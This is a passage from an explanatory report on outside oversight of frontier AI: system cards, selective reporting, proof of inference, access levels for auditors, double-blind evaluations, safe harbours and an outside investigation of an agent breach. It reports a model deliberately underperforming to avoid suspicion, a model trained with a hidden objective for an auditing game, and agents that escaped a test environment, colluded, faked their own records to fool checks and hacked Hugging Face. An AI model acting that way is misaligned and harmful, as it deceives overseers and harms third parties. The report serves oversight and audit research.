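Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. He acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry needed shared safety measures urgently enough to justify disclosing them.

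Outside researchers started using the data at once. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency" and took the data as evidence that pretraining was still improving models. Narayanan and colleagues had discussed that question in December 2024, when outsiders had little evidence beyond press reports and executives' statements.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR found that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. These measurements give outsiders a much firmer basis for forecasts than an employee's remark that progress feels fast. But a trend that began in February could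 still change, and METR's researchers say that more data would help them interpret it.

However, nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the scores, because the test text comes from the company's private codebase. Outsiders also can't run their own models on the text or check whether it resembles code that the newer models learned from. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and set common safety standards. To do that, they would need a shared test text that none of their models had been trained on, and someone other than the companies to run the test.

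The measure also applies to a model before later training shapes its behaviour, so a low score cannot show whether the finished model deceives people. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that the measure was exactly right for limiting the pace of AI development. The employee still thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

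### System cards and risk reports

Most of what a company publishes about the safety of a particular model appears in its system card or risk report. These documents can include unflattering details. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes how the model obtained the answers to a task without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows readers that the model could behave deceptively, but to judge how often it did, they would need to know how many transcripts the company examined and how it chose them.

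Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published result is true. Suppose a faulty model has a 30% chance of failing each of ten independent safety tests, and it fails three. The company publishes the seven passes. A reader who assumes these were the only tests takes them as strong evidence of safety, because a faulty model would pass all seven only about 8% of the time (0.7<sup>7</sup>). But three failures in ten is what one would expect from a faulty model. The company may not intend to deceive anyone, since its staff may leave out the failed tests because they sincerely think those tests were badly designed. If the company listed every test it ran, readers would at least know to ask about the other three.

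Undisclosed test conditions cause a similar problem. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, a company that gives it one attempt per target will report a success rate of about 10%, while a company that gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65%. Both figures are accurate, but readers who don't know how many attempts the model had can't compare them or tell which is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. Results can also depend on time limits, tools, the wording of instructions, and whether the company tested the public model or a helpful-only version.

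Even a fully described test may not support the conclusion a company draws from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but it does not establish the general scientific reasoning that some developers have claimed from it.

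Models have since proved major theorems, so a claim that goes beyond its evidence may still turn out to be true. Assuming that it will is more dangerous when the claim is about safety. A model that behaves well in a thousand short simulated conversations may behave differently during days of work on a real computer network, and Anthropic found serious incidents with Mythos Preview in such long sessions. Salaudeen and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to state what each evaluation is meant to show, and why it is valid evidence, before they deploy AI in critical areas such as healthcare.

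In the o3 experiment's promise-keeping task, the same late version of the model would have looked honest in 91% of trials or in 13%, depending on what it believed about its grader. If a model guesses that its examiners reward honesty, a company could accurately report the 91% in a system card, and readers would still learn little about what the model does when it expects a different reward. Outsiders with only the card could not discover that behavior, and they would also lack anything the company had kept for a private version of its risk report.

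The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, measures how much developers disclose about their models. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies averaged 40 out of 100 in the latest edition (December 2025), significantly lower than the previous year. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest scores in the Index's history, and disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

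The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, ranked in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

These scores are already dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models they cover, including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the Index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The Index measures whether a company has disclosed information, not whether that information is true or reassuring, so a developer could raise its score by carefully describing a poor safety test. Readers can use the Index to see which information is missing, but not to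 rank companies by how safe their models are.

### Proving which model answered

Even a complete and accurate system card describes only one model, and users cannot normally tell whether that model is the one answering them. An intermediary might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the replies. Evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company later sells.

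Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a possible solution, a cryptographic system called FlashProve. Inference means running a trained model to produce a reply. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. For each reply, it computes a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists uses Anthropic has in mind, including letting regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models.

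In principle, a company could print the fingerprint in a system card. Outside evaluators would demand a proof with every reply during their tests, and customers could later demand proofs with the same fingerprint. If the company quietly changed the weights after the evaluation, it could not produce valid proofs for the new model under the old fingerprint. At present, outsiders have to take the company's word that it has not changed the weights.

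FlashProve is still a prototype. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, and each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens. Proving a reply takes about 70 to 95 times as much computing time as producing it. One high-end chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, so a thousand test exchanges of the maximum length would take under three hours. A regulator could run spot checks, but a company could hardly prove every reply it sells. The token limit also makes it impossible to prove the long working sessions in which Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared.

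Anthropic used Lean to prove that the protocol accepts only valid claims, but someone still has to compare the formal version with the software people run. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the developers do not promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the working code match exactly. Outsiders can look for discrepancies in this case because the software is public.

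A valid proof shows which weights produced a reply, but not how the company trained them, whether the reply is true, or whether the model is safe. It also would not prevent selective reporting, since the company in the example above could attach valid proofs to its seven passed tests and leave out the three failures.

Proof of inference also covers only the computation that a company chooses to prove. A company could serve an approved model to the public, with proofs, while its staff used a stronger one without them. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying mostly on such checks to slow AI development. Regulators would also need ways to detect undeclared computation. And if a future agreement allowed some training to continue, they would have to check that the training stayed within agreed limits, which is probably a harder technical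 problem.

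## Structured access for outside researchers

Outsiders can check a proof or read a published score without access to the model, but much safety research requires it. Structured access lets researchers study a model through an interface or on premises that the company controls, without receiving a copy. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022, when a developer's obvious choices were to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back, or to keep the model private. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide what each user may do, watch for misuse and withdraw permission.

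An interface built to prevent misuse may be of little use for research. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager therefore asked what access each kind of research needs. They distinguished sampling a model's outputs from inspecting its internals, training it further and modifying it. Someone measuring how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice needs only its outputs, while someone studying whether the model internally represents the advice as false has to see its internal activity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes Bucknall and Trager's complaint that there was "little clarity" about which functions would help researchers most.

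Casper and colleagues argued the following year that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they try. If somebody has trained a model to sabotage code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, a black-box tester will probably discover this only by happening to use the phrase. Someone who can search the training data or watch the model's internal activity has other ways to find it.

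### Levels of access and assurance

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access so that companies, evaluators and regulators could state precisely what they were offering or asking for. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The middle level, grey-box access, gives evaluators a limited view of a model's internals.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
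|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the written reasoning, switch safety filters off | System prompt, topics covered in training, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on their own data, see the probability of each token, see how the filters respond | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
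| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change internal activity, inspect the filters directly | Full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, rules for internal use | More than 20 business days |

AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a public account, because it includes checkpoints and helpful-only versions. At AL2, evaluators can use token probabilities to estimate how likely an answer is with fewer samples, and further training can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. At AL3, they can look for internal signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

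The same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a whole company.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
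| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

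The unit of audit is the company because an audit of one product can mislead. A developer might protect its public interface well but guard its weights badly, or apply strict rules to the public model and none to a stronger one that only staff use.

At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of its tests and ask staff whether people follow the written rules. That would give them a fair chance of catching the company in the earlier example, which published seven passed tests and left out three failures. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors do.

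They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Hurel and colleagues note that this access includes internal components and model versions without safeguards "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring companies to give evaluators who monitor a model after its release the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the model's written reasoning. They infer that evaluators should probably get the same before release, because the security risks are similar.

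Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most about a quarter of that time.

The Code does not specify which kinds of access count as "appropriate". The word can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these meanings to their three levels of access. Best practice is what model providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If no provider offers more than black-box access, an evaluator who relies on that standard has little basis for demanding more.

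Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a MINT Research digest of work on AI oversight. Under SB 315, a state law signed in July 2026, these developers must commission audits of their compliance from January 2028 and publish summaries. Since they commission the audits, they will presumably choose the auditors.

### What deeper access finds

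*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game that researchers at Anthropic used to test the value of deeper access. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from its automated grader. The model had learned from invented documents that the grader favored odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it added chocolate to dishes where chocolate did not belong.

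Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. Their methods included searching the training data, getting the model to behave in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this as earlier work that treats auditing as a question of access.

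The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one failed team is weak evidence, since its members may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two an auditor needs more. The training data also contained documents about the grader's supposed preferences. A goal that emerged by accident might leave no such documents for auditors to find.

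For each of three audit tasks, Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They independently varied how much information from inside the audited model the probe was given (access), how many queries it had to work with (data), and how large it was (compute). At the lowest level of access, the probe was given only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind that answer, then the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting with those closest to the output. They ran every combination 64 times.

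In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

If a model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 50% from another, the gap in approval rates is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. With simple random sampling, going from 4 queries to 100 would cut the typical error to about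 a fifth.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer secretly answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen because it is similar but gets the opposite answer. A lender could use this trick to make a rejected applicant appear approved. The task used 1,500 small classifiers, and the probe had to separate honest responses from swapped ones. Its score is the chance that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

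A probe that saw only the final answer scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score behind the answer raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model, or probes larger than the smallest, made little difference. Access mattered more than either because the early layers carry traces of the input, while a bare "yes" does not. Even with all this access, the average score was only about 0.69, which is far from reliable. A cryptographic proof of inference like FlashProve should catch the same trick without revealing any internals, if the proof covers both the auditor's query and the reply.

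For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered questions about whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98.

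These scores held only for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question. On one new kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds. Even an auditor with full access could therefore miss an important lie if it was of a kind they hadn't anticipated.

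The first two tasks are weak evidence of how much access matters for frontier systems, because their classifiers take five numbers as input and have three small hidden layers. They illustrate why internals can matter, since the reasoning about what an output contains applies to a model of any size, but the percentages do not carry over. The lie-detection results are closer to real audits, although those models lied because of instructions or pressure that researchers had designed, and a frontier model with a goal of its own might lie differently. A probe that read only the text scored from 0.78 to 0.91 across the four models, so an access rule that suits one model may be wrong for another. Auditors with better methods might also learn more from the same access.

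Charnock and colleagues argued that one kind of access generally cannot replace another. The manipulation task supports this claim, but the fairness task is an exception. A regulator checking a hiring system for discrimination could reasonably accept more queries instead of access to the system's internals. More queries would not help, however, if the regulator suspected the company of tampering with the answers.

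### Testers' working conditions

Most testers in 2026 had far less access than these schemes recommend. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face breach, reports that some got days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers, so they soon reached the company's limit on requests.

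Short deadlines and usage caps make rare behaviour easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the shared connection allows each tester 100 sessions a day, five working days provide 500 sessions and a 39% chance. The EU Code's 20 days would raise the chance to 86%. A truthful report that five days of testing found no evidence of the behaviour therefore offers little reassurance.

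Tests have also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models must exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the models.

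Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed many of these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. A tester who complains publicly about a five-day deadline risks being denied access to the next model.

Researchers without early access also face the safeguards on public models, such as the refusals that obstructed work on AI control. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers vetted security researchers more permissive models, but Hurel and colleagues point out that it covers no other kind of testing. Anthropic's verification programmes leave the same gap.

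Apollo Research wants outsiders to have access to models during training. It worries that a model may start scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, partway through training, and that later training may only teach it to hide this from anyone who tests the finished version. According to MINT Research, Apollo proposed three tiers of access in July 2026. Evaluators would first get intermediate checkpoints, as Apollo did for its o3 experiments. With more access, they would also examine the training data, the tasks and the records of the model's attempts at them. At the deepest tier, they would review what the developer did each time it noticed a warning sign.

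This last kind of review matters because a series of reasonable corrections can add up to a bad result. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming written reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, the model may learn only to write reasoning that looks better. Apollo says such assessments could run alongside training without delaying a release. But it doubts that companies will buy them as help with debugging, because companies already look hard for faults that hurt their products and have the least reason to look for the faults that need an outside reviewer.

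### Tests the company cannot read

Access usually exposes confidential information from both the company and the evaluator. Evaluators who test a model through the company's interface have to send the company their questions. If those questions end up in training data, later models may score well because they have seen the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and several partners tried to prevent this with a double-blind evaluation, which hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

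The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the partners' technical report, explains that an enclave does not keep two users' secrets from each other by itself, so they had to build that protection on top. MINT Research describes the steps:

1. Google and the evaluator each submit the code they want to run, hiding the parts that contain trade secrets.
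2. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out over the network.
3. Both sides approve the code, and the hardware certifies that the enclave is running that code and nothing else.
4. The encrypted weights and questions enter the enclave, and the model answers.
5. The evaluator alone decrypts and grades the answers.

In a new pilot, AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The pilot protected confidential material on both sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security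 Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

The protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was too complicated to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect or the software could check, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the certificate showing what the enclave was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The test used a small, cheap model that fitted on a single chip. The encryption should slow such tests by less than 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

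The pilot gave outsiders more freedom in what they could run than in what they could see or publish. AVERI could ask Gemini anything without telling Google beforehand, but it had only black-box access. It gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method without any safety score. The public therefore learned that such a test is possible, but not how Gemini performed. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several companies, including Google DeepMind.

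### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies have good reasons to be careful about who gets access. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier companies, and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They rated querying the model among the safest, though a competitor can still train a copy on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

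Stolen passwords, and accounts left open after a project ends, increase the danger at every level of access. Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar precautions such as logging every session, screening evaluators, setting accounts to expire automatically, and keeping weights in secure enclaves. For experiments that alter a model, a company can provide a separate copy and delete it afterwards.

Google supported the project. The ratings reflect expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations. The most relevant example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta gave out copies of the model, which structured access avoids. The DeepSeek case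 is also a weak argument against admitting researchers, because any paying customer can send queries.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another without leaking any documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest copying the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. This arrangement suits a large auditing firm better than an academic, whose next paper may draw on what they learned.

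Companies have a weak case for objecting to the price of outside evaluations. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in September 2026, so about eight minutes of it would pay for a $1 million audit. A more serious problem is that evaluations take up the time of the few employees who know the systems well enough to help, particularly just before a release. Charnock and colleagues propose that each company appoint one person to coordinate evaluations and adopt standard terms, so that staff do not have to negotiate every project from scratch. A long evaluation can also become outdated if the company keeps changing the model, which is a reason to let evaluators continue with newer versions rather than give them less time.

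### Legal safe harbours

A researcher who has only a public account may also face legal risks. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, but researchers have to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. They could lose their accounts or be sued even if they report every flaw privately.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The promise about accounts is needed because researchers who are safe from lawsuits still cannot work without access to the model.

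Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours if researchers follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a gap in liability, in which nobody would be responsible if a test caused harm. The conditions matter because a researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen does something useful by reporting it to the company, but not by publishing the instructions, whatever their intentions.

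Unlike the other schemes, a safe harbour lets researchers start work without waiting for a company to choose them, so it protects harsh and friendly critics equally. But it doesn't give researchers access to weights, checkpoints or logs. If the company can decide case by case who acted in good faith, it regains much of its control over who may do the research.

### What access leaves unequal

Two people with identical permissions can still differ greatly in how much research they can do. A company's researchers can run a test thousands of times on its own chips, while an academic may have to stop when a grant runs out. Even if a philanthropist paid for more computing power, the company would have to allow the extra queries. Staff also work with a model's predecessors and successors for years. An outside researcher given even 20 business days has little time to learn how an unfamiliar system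 behaves, design a test and repeat the experiments that fail.

Much of what staff know is not written down. They remember which training runs went wrong, which tests they have stopped trusting, and which colleague to ask about a strange result. Interviews can convey some of this, but an outsider has to know what to ask. An interface to a model gives outsiders very little of the knowledge about safety training that Shlegeris valued most. Evaluators who work alongside staff may pick up more.

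Companies usually decide whom to admit and don't have to explain refusals. Brundage has suggested that audited companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditors, or that the industry could pool its money to pay for them. Similarly, an independent panel could judge applications for research access, as with telescope time. Of the four assurance levels, only AAL-4 explicitly calls for independently selected teams, and Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible when they proposed it.

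## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, for the rest. METR is the only outside group that has investigated what the models did and published its findings. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account. METR's report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune (2026).

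### The terms

OpenAI chose the investigators. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 29 and August 16, whereas METR's later review at Anthropic took eleven weeks. METR accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

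The two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand. The Decoder reported that METR had recently urged companies to let independent researchers investigate serious incidents, including what motives drove a model's misbehaviour and how training produced them. Six of the seven questions resembled ones in that proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the models would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had led to the behaviour. It also excluded most questions about OpenAI's own conduct, including how well its safeguards worked, the full extent of the security failure, and the quality of the company's own investigation.

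OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material the investigators saw came from July 7 or later. OpenAI's report describes important events before and after that period. In May, agents (copies of a model that each work through a task with little supervision) were already leaving one another messages without permission. On July 19, agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

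The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited written reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not query the research model, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. They therefore could not run the most obvious experiment, which was to change the model's instructions and see whether it still cheated.

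OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed some context about how the research model had been trained and used. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this, since nobody else outside OpenAI has the full version.

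### The seven answers

The table separates what the investigators could examine in the logs from what they had to accept from OpenAI.

| Question | Answer | Evidence in the logs | Taken from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Each model's share | That the research model was not intended for release |
| What were their instructions? | To attack a program through one specified flaw and no other | The instructions themselves | A researcher's remark that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases |
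| What happened, and in what order? | Agents began cooperating to cheat on July 8, and hundreds joined the attack on July 11 | Events from July 7 onwards | Almost everything earlier, apart from one transcript |
| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted to find out how the test was scored, and many knew the attack was out of bounds | The written reasoning | Little of importance |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | At least 96 transcripts with faked results | That the transcripts were unredacted |
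| Did they collaborate? | Yes: about 1,200 shared messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack | The messages, matched to their authors | An estimate of how much communication the main message board had captured |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat | The agents' reasoning about their tasks | How OpenAI had really set up the scoring |

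The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the required way. Agents given these tasks soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this scorer. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

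Some agents had ethical doubts, and at least one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some findings from the logs are more reliable than others. Most transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the breach, to read them. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that it had lied. The count of 1,200 agents using the message board is fairly reliable, because a simple text search was enough to identify them. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable, because it depends on Sol's judgement of what other agents meant.

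Incomplete data nearly caused a larger error. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, and its staff selected the transcripts for it. When the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack, they found the source of only three in the roughly 285 transcripts they had by then. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the first set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, chosen by a search that they could understand and check. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and most of the rest to a known agent.

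They learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records, so a report based on the first two days would have missed the most important evidence about concealment.

### What each party knew

Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, drew on a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company could tell that a swarm of AI agents was responsible, but not which model they ran on or who had launched them.

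OpenAI had much of the missing information but had not connected it. OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test of the kind that later produced the breach, and the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. They made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not realise until July 20 that its models might have carried out the attack.

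The public learned of OpenAI's role the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). As of July 24, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). The August reports changed the public picture considerably. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports 700 attackers, up from the one or two previously believed to be involved.

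By then, the investigators knew far more than the public about why the agents had acted as they did, but less than OpenAI about what happened before and after. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

### What the victim's evidence added

Hugging Face's first disclosure is the only account of the breach that OpenAI had no chance to influence. It established that the attack was real and serious before OpenAI knew it was involved. It also meant that OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret, although it might have hidden its own role.

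Hugging Face's records also helped identify the attacker. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The two companies could then be reasonably sure that they were investigating the same attack.

The outside investigators could check one of OpenAI's choices against evidence from Hugging Face. OpenAI said it ended the study period on July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face reported shutting the intruders out on the same date, and the transcripts show agents losing access. METR also used both companies' timelines for some technical details.

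Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems, but not their reasoning or what happened inside OpenAI. Its later evidence was also less independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the 23-page report Hugging Face published in late July, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive praising OpenAI's help. Such cooperation is sensible after a breach, but it makes the July 16 disclosure the better test of OpenAI's account. The takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure had no outside victim with a comparable log, and the investigators' terms excluded it too.

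Unequal access to models also affected Hugging Face's own investigation. The company first tried to analyse its log with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It had to use an open-weight model instead. When METR's investigators ran into similar filters at OpenAI, OpenAI switched the filters off.

### Why SB 53 did not compel a report

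California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

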